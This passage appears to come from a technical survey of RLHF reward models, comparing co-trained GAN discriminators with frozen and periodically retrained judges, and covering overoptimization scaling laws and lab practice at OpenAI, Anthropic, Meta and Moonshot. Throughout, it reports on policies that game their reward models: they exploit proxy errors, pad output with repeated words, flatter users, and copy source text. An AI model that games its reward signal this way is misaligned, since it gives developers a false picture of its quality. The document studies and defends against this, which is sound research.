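Semeniuta and colleagues also found that most text GANs barely beat random output without maximum-likelihood pretraining. ScratchGAN, the model in *Training language GANs from Scratch*, didn't need that pretraining, though it did use pretrained word embeddings. Its discriminator scores every partial sentence, so each token gets a reward without rollouts. The DeepMind team used batches of 512 or 768 sentences to reduce noise in the policy gradient, and regularized the discriminator heavily to keep it from memorizing the real sentences.

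None of ScratchGAN's 50 training runs, each with a different random seed, diverged or collapsed onto a few outputs. The main measure was the Fréchet embedding distance, which compares a sentence encoder's representations of real and generated sentences (lower is better). ScratchGAN scored 0.015 on news text, against 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like model without pretraining, and did slightly better than a model trained by maximum likelihood. Its perplexity was much worse, at 154 against 42 for the maximum-likelihood model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. It favors the model trained to minimize it, but a gap that large also means ScratchGAN gave too little probability to much of what people write.

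*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) started from pretrained models instead, with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) as the generator and RoBERTa (125 million) as the discriminator. The discriminator received a real and a generated text for the same prompt and estimated which was real. PPO trained the generator. At first, 30% of the generator's training samples were human-written texts with a fixed high reward, and this share then declined.

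On tasks with a prompt, TextGAIL beat a GPT-2 model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood. On CommonGEN, where the model writes a sentence from a few given words, TextGAIL's BLEU score was 16.2 against 15.7, and its output was more varied. Crowd workers preferred its sentences 60% of the time and the other model's 35%. For story endings, the figures were 61% and 23%. On news text without a prompt, the workers were evenly split.

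TextGAIL's discriminator was trained only to tell human-written text from generated text, but it also learned something about quality. It chose the sensible ending to a story 79% of the time. Without RoBERTa's pretraining, its accuracy was 51%, about chance.

### Was the moving judge to blame?

*Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) lists "moving rewards" among the problems of text GANs. Wu and colleagues attribute the noise in the generator's gradients to the changing discriminator. Yet both papers include runs in which a text GAN failed, then worked after a different change, while the discriminator continued to be updated.

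Lamprier and colleagues trained T5, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters. As the generator gets better at fooling the discriminator, its rewards rise, and without normalization its updates grow too. Dividing each update by the batch's total discriminator score prevented this growth, and a carefully tuned learning rate schedule did nearly as well. In *ColdGANs* (2020), Scialom, Dray and colleagues changed how a T5 of the same size explores during training by sampling mostly from its more likely outputs. They then reweighted the samples so that the gradient was still that of the original generator.

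| Task and measure | Failing run | Change | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions, BLEU, higher is better (Scialom and colleagues) | 18.84 | Sample closer to the likeliest text | 20.55 |
| Writing questions, BLEU, higher is better (Lamprier and colleagues) | 11.2 | Normalize the size of updates | 19.7 |
| CommonGEN, perplexity, lower is better (Wu and colleagues) | 111 | Add PPO | 14.9 |
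| CommonGEN, perplexity, lower is better (Wu and colleagues) | 133 | Add human-written samples | 14.9 |

Maximum likelihood scored about 19.7 in both question-writing experiments, so one repaired GAN beat it and the other matched it. Training the discriminator alongside the generator is therefore not enough to make a text GAN fail. It might still make training more fragile, and some ablations separate that effect from other possible causes better than others do.

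The early GANs and their maximum likelihood baselines used similarly small networks, so size can't explain why the GANs performed worse. Larger pretrained models alone didn't fix the problem. When Wu and colleagues put pretrained models into SeqGAN, it diverged, with a perplexity of 140.

**Sparse reward.** Semeniuta and colleagues compared three versions of SeqGAN with different rewards. On a five-point scale, human raters gave 3.5 to the version with one reward per sequence, 3.3 to the one with a reward per token and 2.8 to the one with rollouts. The plain language model got 3.4. Rewards per token did improve variety. Scialom and colleagues, however, beat maximum likelihood with a single yes-or-no reward per text. The ScratchGAN paper calls dense rewards a key ingredient, but its ablation can't confirm this because even the weakest model had them.

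Noisy gradients are a better-supported alternative explanation. Larger batches gave the biggest improvement in ScratchGAN's ablation, and they reduce noise without freezing the discriminator. Most of the other fixes have two effects. PPO, for example, limits each policy update, which reduces the damage from noise but also gives the discriminator time to catch up.

Sampling closer to the most likely text also reduces noise, but it changes what the discriminator learns. Scialom and colleagues trained a discriminator on ordinary samples from T5, then tested it on text T5 produced by always choosing the most likely word. It gave that text a 76% chance of being human, almost the same as the 79% it gave real human text. The discriminator badly misjudged the kind of output people would see in use because its training data didn't cover it. A frozen reward model trained on the same samples would have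 the same gap.

None of these ablations adds a **KL penalty**. The nearest evidence is that TextGAIL diverged without human-written samples and that the early GANs did best with tiny learning rates. Human-written samples and tiny learning rates both keep the generator near human text or its pretrained state, as a KL penalty would. But a tiny learning rate also slows the change in the discriminator's task, so it may have helped for either reason.

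Training can fail when the discriminator distinguishes generated text from real text too easily. SeqGAN's run with short pretraining is a direct example. ScratchGAN also failed when its discriminator took five steps for each generator step, and regularizing the discriminator helped. But in TextGAIL, starting the discriminator from a pretrained model raised BLEU from 15.1 to 16.2, so a stronger discriminator is not always harmful.

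If the generator kept cycling back to old behavior that the discriminator had forgotten, replaying the generator's earlier text to the discriminator should help. Scialom and colleagues did find slight forgetting. A discriminator gave the generator's current text a 23% chance of being human and text from one epoch earlier 31%. But removing replay from their best system only lowered BLEU from 20.55 to 20.52, and training ScratchGAN against past versions made no difference either. Both systems were already stable, and Scialom and colleagues replayed only 1% of the data, so cycling may still have occurred in the GANs that failed.

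A model can also lose variety when its reward is fixed, so the loss alone doesn't show that a changing discriminator is responsible. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) used policy gradient to train a translation model on BLEU, a fixed formula with no learned component. The entropy of the model's next-word predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while its BLEU score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. Choshen and colleagues suspected that such gains came from the narrowing of the predictions itself. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes this, because giving every output the same reward also narrowed the predictions but didn't noticeably improve the translations.

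A direct test would train one discriminator, freeze a copy, let the original keep learning, and train the same generator against each. None of these ablations does that. The closest, SeqGAN's test of a rarely updated discriminator, favors the discriminator that keeps learning. The GAD paper ran a similar comparison in 2025 while distilling GPT-5. By then, text GANs had moved past their early failures, and discriminators had worked with large pretrained models, including a 3-billion-parameter T5 that Lamprier and colleagues trained in 2022.

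## Optimizing against a frozen reward model: the measurements of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

A frozen reward model doesn't update in response to the policy, so the two can't cycle as a GAN's generator and discriminator can. But its errors also stay fixed, and a policy exploits more of them the longer it trains against the model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes during this training.

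### A reward model in place of human labelers

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a *gold reward model*, the 6-billion-parameter judge from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model fine-tuned on human demonstrations writes pairs of responses to instructions.
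2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better.
3. The researchers train a smaller *proxy* reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and freeze it.
4. They optimize a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxy and check its responses with the gold model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized against the proxy in two ways. The first, *best-of-n sampling*, does not change the policy's parameters. It samples $n$ responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

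Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling, this is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. With PPO, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, is a more convenient scale.

### The rise and fall of true quality

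The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The score is zero for the initial policy, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which also depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero gives

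$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$ for reinforcement learning, values chosen here only to keep the arithmetic simple, the policy peaks at $d=e^2$, or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55. It is then 1.48 standard deviations better than at the start. The gain shrinks to 1.24 at a divergence of 144 and to zero at 403. The proxy's score rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

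Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to $n$ = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right near the start of training.

Gao and colleagues connect $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to two kinds of error. The first is noise in the proxy score. If the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then selecting for a high proxy score favors high gold scores and high noise equally. On average, the gold score rises by only half a point for each point the proxy score gains, and the paper attributes this shortfall to $\alpha$.

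True quality can fall only if the proxy fails in some other way. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues think such failures on unfamiliar text, which retraining is meant to reduce, explain most of the $\beta$ term.

### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. With reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect because the formula for the peak gain has $\beta$ in an exponent. In the numerical example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gain to about 3.0. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters didn't make it overoptimize faster. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger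 one started out better and gained less.

Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved it.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

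$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The reason for the logarithm is that comparisons only provide information about the responses in them, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from 1,000 to a million comparisons would double the KL divergence worth allowing and raise the gain by only about 40%.

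Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores, although plain $\log M$ did almost as well for the smallest proxy. They trained no policies, and instead used best-of-n and a reweighting of samples that imitates KL-penalized training. Their theory assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't limit what retraining with fresh samples could achieve.

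In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. The proxy score at that distance was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two scores was wider. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The penalty is still useful for limiting runs that nobody stops by hand.

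KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. PPO had a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, yet at equal proxy scores PPO eventually reached a higher gold score.

### What the curves predict for retraining

The paper has a short section on iterated RLHF. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ covered in each round add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final gold score is

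$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gain. In the numerical example, covering the distance of 7.4 in four rounds instead of one raises the gain from 1.48 to 3.53. Retraining does not remove the losses reflected in $\alpha$.

The formula's prediction depends mostly on the assumption of constant coefficients, which means that every new judge is as reliable on the latest policy's text as the first judge was on the original policy's. Four rounds that each ran to their own peak would then give four times the gain of one, and a policy could never return to an old exploit. Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they list testing its assumptions as future work. Wolf and colleagues later ran four rounds in a simulation of this kind.

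In a forum comment, Leo Gao also compared the experiment with GANs. The frozen proxy was trained only on samples from the original policy, while a GAN's discriminator constantly gets new data. Iterated RLHF is closer to a GAN because it keeps training the reward model on new data, so Gao expects it to reduce overoptimization, specifically the $\beta$ term.

Gao considers overoptimization largely unrelated to *mode collapse*, in which a GAN's generator produces only a few kinds of output. The causes may well differ, but the results can look alike. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a story-writing model against a frozen reward model. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Like the translation models trained on BLEU, this policy lost variety even though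 its reward function stayed fixed.

### Advantages of keeping the judge fixed

With a frozen reward model, a change in the average score on the same prompts must come from the policy. This makes experiments easier to reproduce and compare. Developers can train several policies against one reward model, with different algorithms or random seeds, and put their scores on the same scale. If each policy had its own co-trained reward model, one policy might score higher only because its reward model gives higher scores.

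Freezing the reward model also saves work. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) points out that each round of iterated RLHF needs another batch of human labels and another training run.

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured suggests a safeguard in which the developer saves copies of the policy during training, has people compare the copies' responses, and keeps the best one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends checking the final system against held-out human judgments instead of relying on its reward model score. If the developer also uses those judgments to choose which copy to keep, a fair estimate of that copy's quality requires a fresh set.

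Early stopping works best when quality rises to a single peak and then falls. With periodic retraining, quality might fall in one round and rise again in the next, so a decline would be a weaker reason to stop. In either case, early stopping can only recover the best policy that training has already produced.

### An accurate judge can still teach slowly

A frozen reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little signal to learn from. The policy gradient depends on differences between the scores of the policy's own responses. A reward model may rank those responses perfectly but score them almost alike, perhaps because its large score differences are between responses the policy never generates.

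Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the *reward variance*:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance, averaged over the training prompts, raised to the power $-1/3$. Cutting this average to a thousandth of its value raises the minimum time tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a judge that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if that judge gives a high score to one good response that the policy sometimes writes.

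The proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparisons between judges also assume a tabular policy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore the size of the updates, but it would also amplify any noise.

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models and used another reward model as the gold standard. They put all the scores on a common scale so that a reward model wouldn't have higher variance just because its scores were larger numbers. They trained some of the reward models on the policy's own responses and others on an existing dataset.

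| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold model with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed gold model ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score did. Over longer runs, policies trained on the proxies stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse. Accuracy therefore matters more for how far the policy can improve than for how quickly it improves at first.

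The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families against four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. Training against the reward model with the highest variance always increased that model's own score the most, but it was inaccurate, so much of the increase didn't carry over to the gold score.

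These comparisons used different starting policies, but a single policy also changes during training. A frozen reward model that separated the policy's early responses well may barely separate its later ones, and retraining on recent samples could restore the separation. The first two rows of the table support this, because training the reward model on the policy's own text doubled the variance and improved the accuracy, though only for the policy at the start of training.

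### Limiting overoptimization without retraining

Some defenses change how the policy uses the judge's scores. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on responses whose advantage has the wrong sign, because training then makes a bad response more likely. A reward model usually turns a response into a list of features $h$ and adds them up with learned weights. For each response, Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to those weights that would flip the sign of its advantage $A$:

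$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average feature list of the responses to the same prompt. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta$. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but the features of one are at a distance of 2 from the average and those of the other at 10. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the first keeps 60% of its advantage. The second gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely, although the judge scored it just as high.

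The table gives the share of responses that a gold model preferred to human-written ones. Ordinary training used a variant of GRPO.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |

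SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training did badly. With Pythia 1B, ordinary training would have done worse than SignCert-PO even if stopped at its best point. But Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings using its gold-model results, so a developer would need some trusted judgments for tuning. SignCert-PO also collapsed when the KL penalty was very small.

A developer can also look for signs of exploitation in the reward model's internal representations. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained reward models to discard features that don't help predict preferences. In these models' representations, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were far from those of the original policy. A developer can use the share of such outliers to decide when to stop training, without collecting new human labels. However,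 this method requires a specially trained reward model, because the pattern didn't appear in standard ones.

Dandapanthula and colleagues correct the judge once, before the main training run. A judge can look accurate on ordinary samples and still have a serious flaw. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses contains an error that earns an extra point from the judge, and all other responses score the same. With $\beta=0.1$ in the KL-penalized objective, the optimal policy would make this error about 96% of the time, but 200 labeled samples from the reference model would have an 82% chance of including no example of it. They therefore sample from the policy that optimizing against the uncorrected judge would produce, giving extra weight to that policy's less likely responses. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), labels for these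 samples reduced reward hacking, while labels for ordinary samples did not.

Baldo and colleagues keep the reward model frozen but change the reward during training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor, and can add a written penalty. A second language model then checks every response, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by half a point. In a counseling task, training on the reward model alone raised the score on an outside benchmark to 3.69, but the score then fell to 3.39. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The objective is no longer fixed, because the same response can lose points when a new penalty is added.

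Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model to penalize the bad habits they had discovered. They added about 15,000 pairs that marked these habits as worse to the original 30,000 or so, then trained a policy against the new reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy's new bad habits were mostly different from the old ones. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. They retrained only once, and the preferred response in each new pair had to score well under the old reward model, so the new one may have inherited some of its mistakes. Fresh human comparisons might have worked better.

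## Reward models retrained between rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI was retraining a reward model on fresh human labels in 2019, three years before Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a policy overoptimizes a frozen one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style, and the others were summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles. Labelers picked the best of four responses to each prompt.

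Ziegler and colleagues collected these labels both offline and online. In offline collection, labelers saw only the original language model's responses, and the reward model finished training before the policy began. In online collection, labelers kept judging the current policy's responses while PPO was running. The reward model was trained once at the start and 19 more times over a run of 2 million responses. This was periodic retraining, since the reward model stayed fixed in between, but the policy continued from where it was each time instead of starting over.

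Each retraining started from the original language model and used every label collected so far. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled each new reward model so that its scores for the original model's text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this step, a new reward model with more widely spread scores would have weakened the KL penalty relative to the reward, even with $\beta$ unchanged.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
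|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Online label collection made no clear difference on the style tasks, perhaps because they needed so few labels. The researchers also held the style policies to a KL divergence of 6 or 10 from the original model, so their text could not differ very much from the reward model's initial training data.

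The advantage on summaries is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, not 64%. Each figure also comes from comparing single training runs, and runs with the same settings varied considerably. In another comparison, labelers preferred a Reddit summarizer trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 60% of the time, although extra data should not hurt. The gap between online and offline collection is only slightly larger, but it appears on both datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

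Retraining could not correct faulty labeling. The online policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers saved time by mainly checking whether sentences were copied, since copied sentences are usually accurate. Training on more of these labels would only have made the reward model favor copying more reliably.

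### Why OpenAI turned to batches

Although online data collection produced the best summaries, Ziegler and colleagues recommended against it. Labeling, reward model training and policy training all ran at once, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. The researchers could not easily test a change to one part alone, and they often switched to offline training to find bugs.

They considered data quality the main limit on their results. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, had to check their work during training. By the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model had sometimes already trained on that person's labels. To catch such workers, Scale mixed in test questions with known answers, but these used the original model's text, so workers could recognize them more easily as the policy's writing changed.

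Labelers' standards could also shift. In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated responses from 1 to 10, and their ratings drifted as they got used to the current policy's output. With such ratings, the score that even an ideal reward model should give a response depends on which policy the labeler has been reading. Comparisons reduce this problem because the labeler sees all the candidates together.

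Ziegler and colleagues also tried combining the policy and the reward model in one network, partly because they hoped this would keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. The reward model had at most 60,000 labeled examples, while the policy trained on 2 million responses. Keeping the reward model accurate required many passes over its small dataset, which led to overfitting.

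Ziegler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which labels are collected in batches between full rounds of policy training, as in iterated RLHF. Engineers can then check the labels before training the reward model on them, and can work on the reward model and the policy separately. Because human labels are expensive, the dataset stays small enough to retrain the reward model from scratch on all of it. These arguments concern engineering and data quality, and Ziegler and colleagues did not list oscillation between the policy and the reward model among the difficulties of live updating.

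According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), Stiennon and colleagues retrained the reward model between rounds in OpenAI's next summarization project. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) applied the same method to agents that build towers on request in a virtual world. In the second of two rounds, the reward model trained on both old and new labels.

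### Anthropic's search for better responses to label

Anthropic retrained its reward models because they became less reliable as responses improved. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic measured this by splitting its comparison data in half and training a reward model on each half. One model supplied the policy's reward, and the other only scored the results. Their scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the other. This test can miss errors that both models share, so it probably understates the problem.

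The team attributed the unreliability to a lack of data on high-scoring responses. The early comparisons used responses from models that seldom scored high, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. A policy trained to maximize the reward model's score writes many more high-scoring responses, which makes it a good source of new comparisons.

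Anthropic ran iterated RLHF for roughly five weeks, with a new round about once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose the better of two responses at each turn, and Anthropic added these comparisons to the older ones to train the next reward model. It collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from the policies trained with reinforcement learning. It already had 44,000 from a model trained without reinforcement learning and 52,000 from best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 responses per prompt.

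Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's output less varied, which could narrow the set of examples used to train the next reward model. Anthropic therefore deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training. This also let crowdworkers compare new policies with old ones directly.

The KL penalty probably did little to keep the loop stable. Anthropic set its coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 points off the policy's reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.1 means that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. In the straight-line example, a coefficient of 0.001 would move the policy's mean from 1 to −1,999 in the first round. Anthropic's policies stopped far short of any such optimum, and its reward models kept training on old comparisons,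 both of which probably mattered more than the penalty.

### A comparison with equal amounts of data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly loop to those trained only on the older data, but the newer policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for this, Anthropic trained two reward models on 44,000 comparisons each, then trained a policy against each one. The first reward model's comparisons used only the original model's responses, while the second's were split evenly between the original model, best-of-n sampling and the policies from the loop. Everything else was the same, and both policies were trained only for helpfulness. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model.

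This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number, but weaker evidence for repeated retraining. Only a third of the mixture came from policies in the loop, so the best-of-n responses may explain part of the gain. The Anthropic team also thought that its crowdworkers had probably improved at the task over time, which would favor the later data. Each reward model stayed frozen while its policy trained, so the experiment could not reveal cycling over several rounds. Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds in a simulation, where the labeler's standards stay fixed.

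Weekly retraining did not eliminate overoptimization. The policies improved during training, but crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions. The Anthropic team attributed a significant part of the mismatch to changes in the text the policies produced. The final reward model was also less accurate on later comparisons. It predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time for the original model's responses, 70% for best-of-n responses and 67% for responses from the weekly retraining loop.

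Retraining a reward model on new labels helps only if the labeled data includes examples of better behavior. To collect harmlessness data, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful response, which steered the conversation toward worse behavior. The data therefore contained few thoughtful answers to dangerous requests. Some early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. More data collected this way would not have improved them much, because flat refusals already scored well. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

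### Meta's weekly batches

Meta ran a much larger version of the loop for its Llama 2 chat models. According to its report, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected annotators' comparisons in weekly batches, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million. It used them to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

Like Anthropic, Meta collected comparisons from its latest chat models before training the next version, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar text. For this, Meta's report cites 2020 work by Scialom and colleagues, whose text GAN experiments found the same weakness in a discriminator.

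Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, old and new, mixed with an equal amount of safety and public data. Meta kept the public data partly because it might make reward hacking harder. Both reward models started from copies of the chat model to give them the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might reward made-up facts because it can't detect them.

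To check these reward models, Meta also scored the chat models with another reward model trained on a range of public datasets. The scores did not diverge. Meta suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason, but it had no comparison with a frozen reward model to test this. The check was also not fully independent, because Meta had also trained the main reward models on public data.

Llama 2 had a smaller advantage over ChatGPT when GPT-4 judged their responses than when Meta's own reward models did, though it still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters put the largest Llama 2 model only about level with ChatGPT, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties.

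### How RLHF-V3 lost its rhymes

RLHF-V3 was better overall than earlier versions, but it had more trouble writing poems that rhymed. The new reward model might have rewarded rhyme less than the old one had, or the policy might have lost the ability to rhyme for reasons unrelated to the change of reward model.

Meta's training method makes forgetting plausible. Up to RLHF-V4, Meta used *rejection sampling* instead of PPO, training each new version to imitate the latest chat model's best-of-n answers. According to the report, each new version also started from the base model, so it could inherit a skill from earlier versions only if their answers displayed it. RLHF-V3 learned only from RLHF-V2's answers, so if few of the selected answers contained good rhymes, RLHF-V3 had little to imitate.

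In later rounds, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions to the policy's training data. It reported that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but gave no figures. This suggests that the policy had forgotten the skill, because the fix changed what the policy imitated, while the reward model was already training on old and new comparisons. If the new reward model had scored rhymes poorly, it would probably have kept rejecting them. A frozen reward model would not have prevented this, since a policy that imitates only the latest answers can lose a rare skill even if the answers' scores never change.

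The evidence is still limited. Meta noticed the problem by reading the model's output and did not specify which reward model ranked the older answers. If Meta kept the original rankings, the old poems could have returned to the training data even if the new reward model scored them poorly. Scoring the same set of poems with successive reward models would have settled this. Ordinary forgetting, which is the explanation Meta gave, remains the better one.

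### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders cannot reproduce the training of even these older systems. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out that Anthropic and Meta did not release all of their data, models and training details. The reports by Ziegler and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta date from 2019 to 2023, so they do not establish how OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta schedules reward model training in 2026.

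The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, describes a judge, called the critic, that keeps learning while the policy trains. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the critic compares pairs of the policy's responses against written criteria. Some criteria describe the assistant's general values, some apply to particular instructions, and others are meant to prevent reward hacking.

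Moonshot first trained the critic on existing preference data, then kept training it during reinforcement learning on the policy's newest answers to tasks with checkable solutions. Moonshot wanted the critic to apply what it learned from those tasks to subjective ones, and to adjust its standards "in lockstep" with the policy.

This approach continuously updates the critic with quality labels, so the critic does not learn to give responses lower scores merely because the policy produced them. Automatic checks also avoid the delays that led OpenAI to favor batches, and they can label far more responses than people can.

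However, the new labels cover different tasks from those on which the critic's judgment matters most. If the policy learns to get high scores from the critic by writing elegant but empty stories, its answers to math problems won't reveal this. Anthropic's crowdworkers and Meta's annotators judged the kind of conversation the policy was being rewarded for, so they could give such an exploit a low rating. Moonshot reported improvements in creative writing and other subjective tasks, but these can't be attributed to the critic's continued training because its description of the critic includes neither an update interval nor a comparison with a frozen critic.

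*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the paper on Moonshot's next model, describes learned judges for chat, coding, search and other work. The judges use several alternative sets of criteria to make reward hacking harder. Moonshot does not disclose in the section on these judges whether it updated them during policy training.

The same report describes a reward that changes on purpose. To make answers shorter, Moonshot alternated between two reward rules, switching after a fixed number of training steps. Under one, a correct answer received its full reward at any length up to the model's maximum. Under the other, an answer over a length budget received nothing, but only on problems the policy already solved often enough. When Moonshot tested the method on an earlier model, answers became 25% to 30% shorter on average, with almost no loss of performance. The second rule depended on the policy's current ability,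 but both rules were fixed in advance and neither came from a judge that was learning from the policy's output.

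## Four rounds of reward model retraining in a controlled simulation

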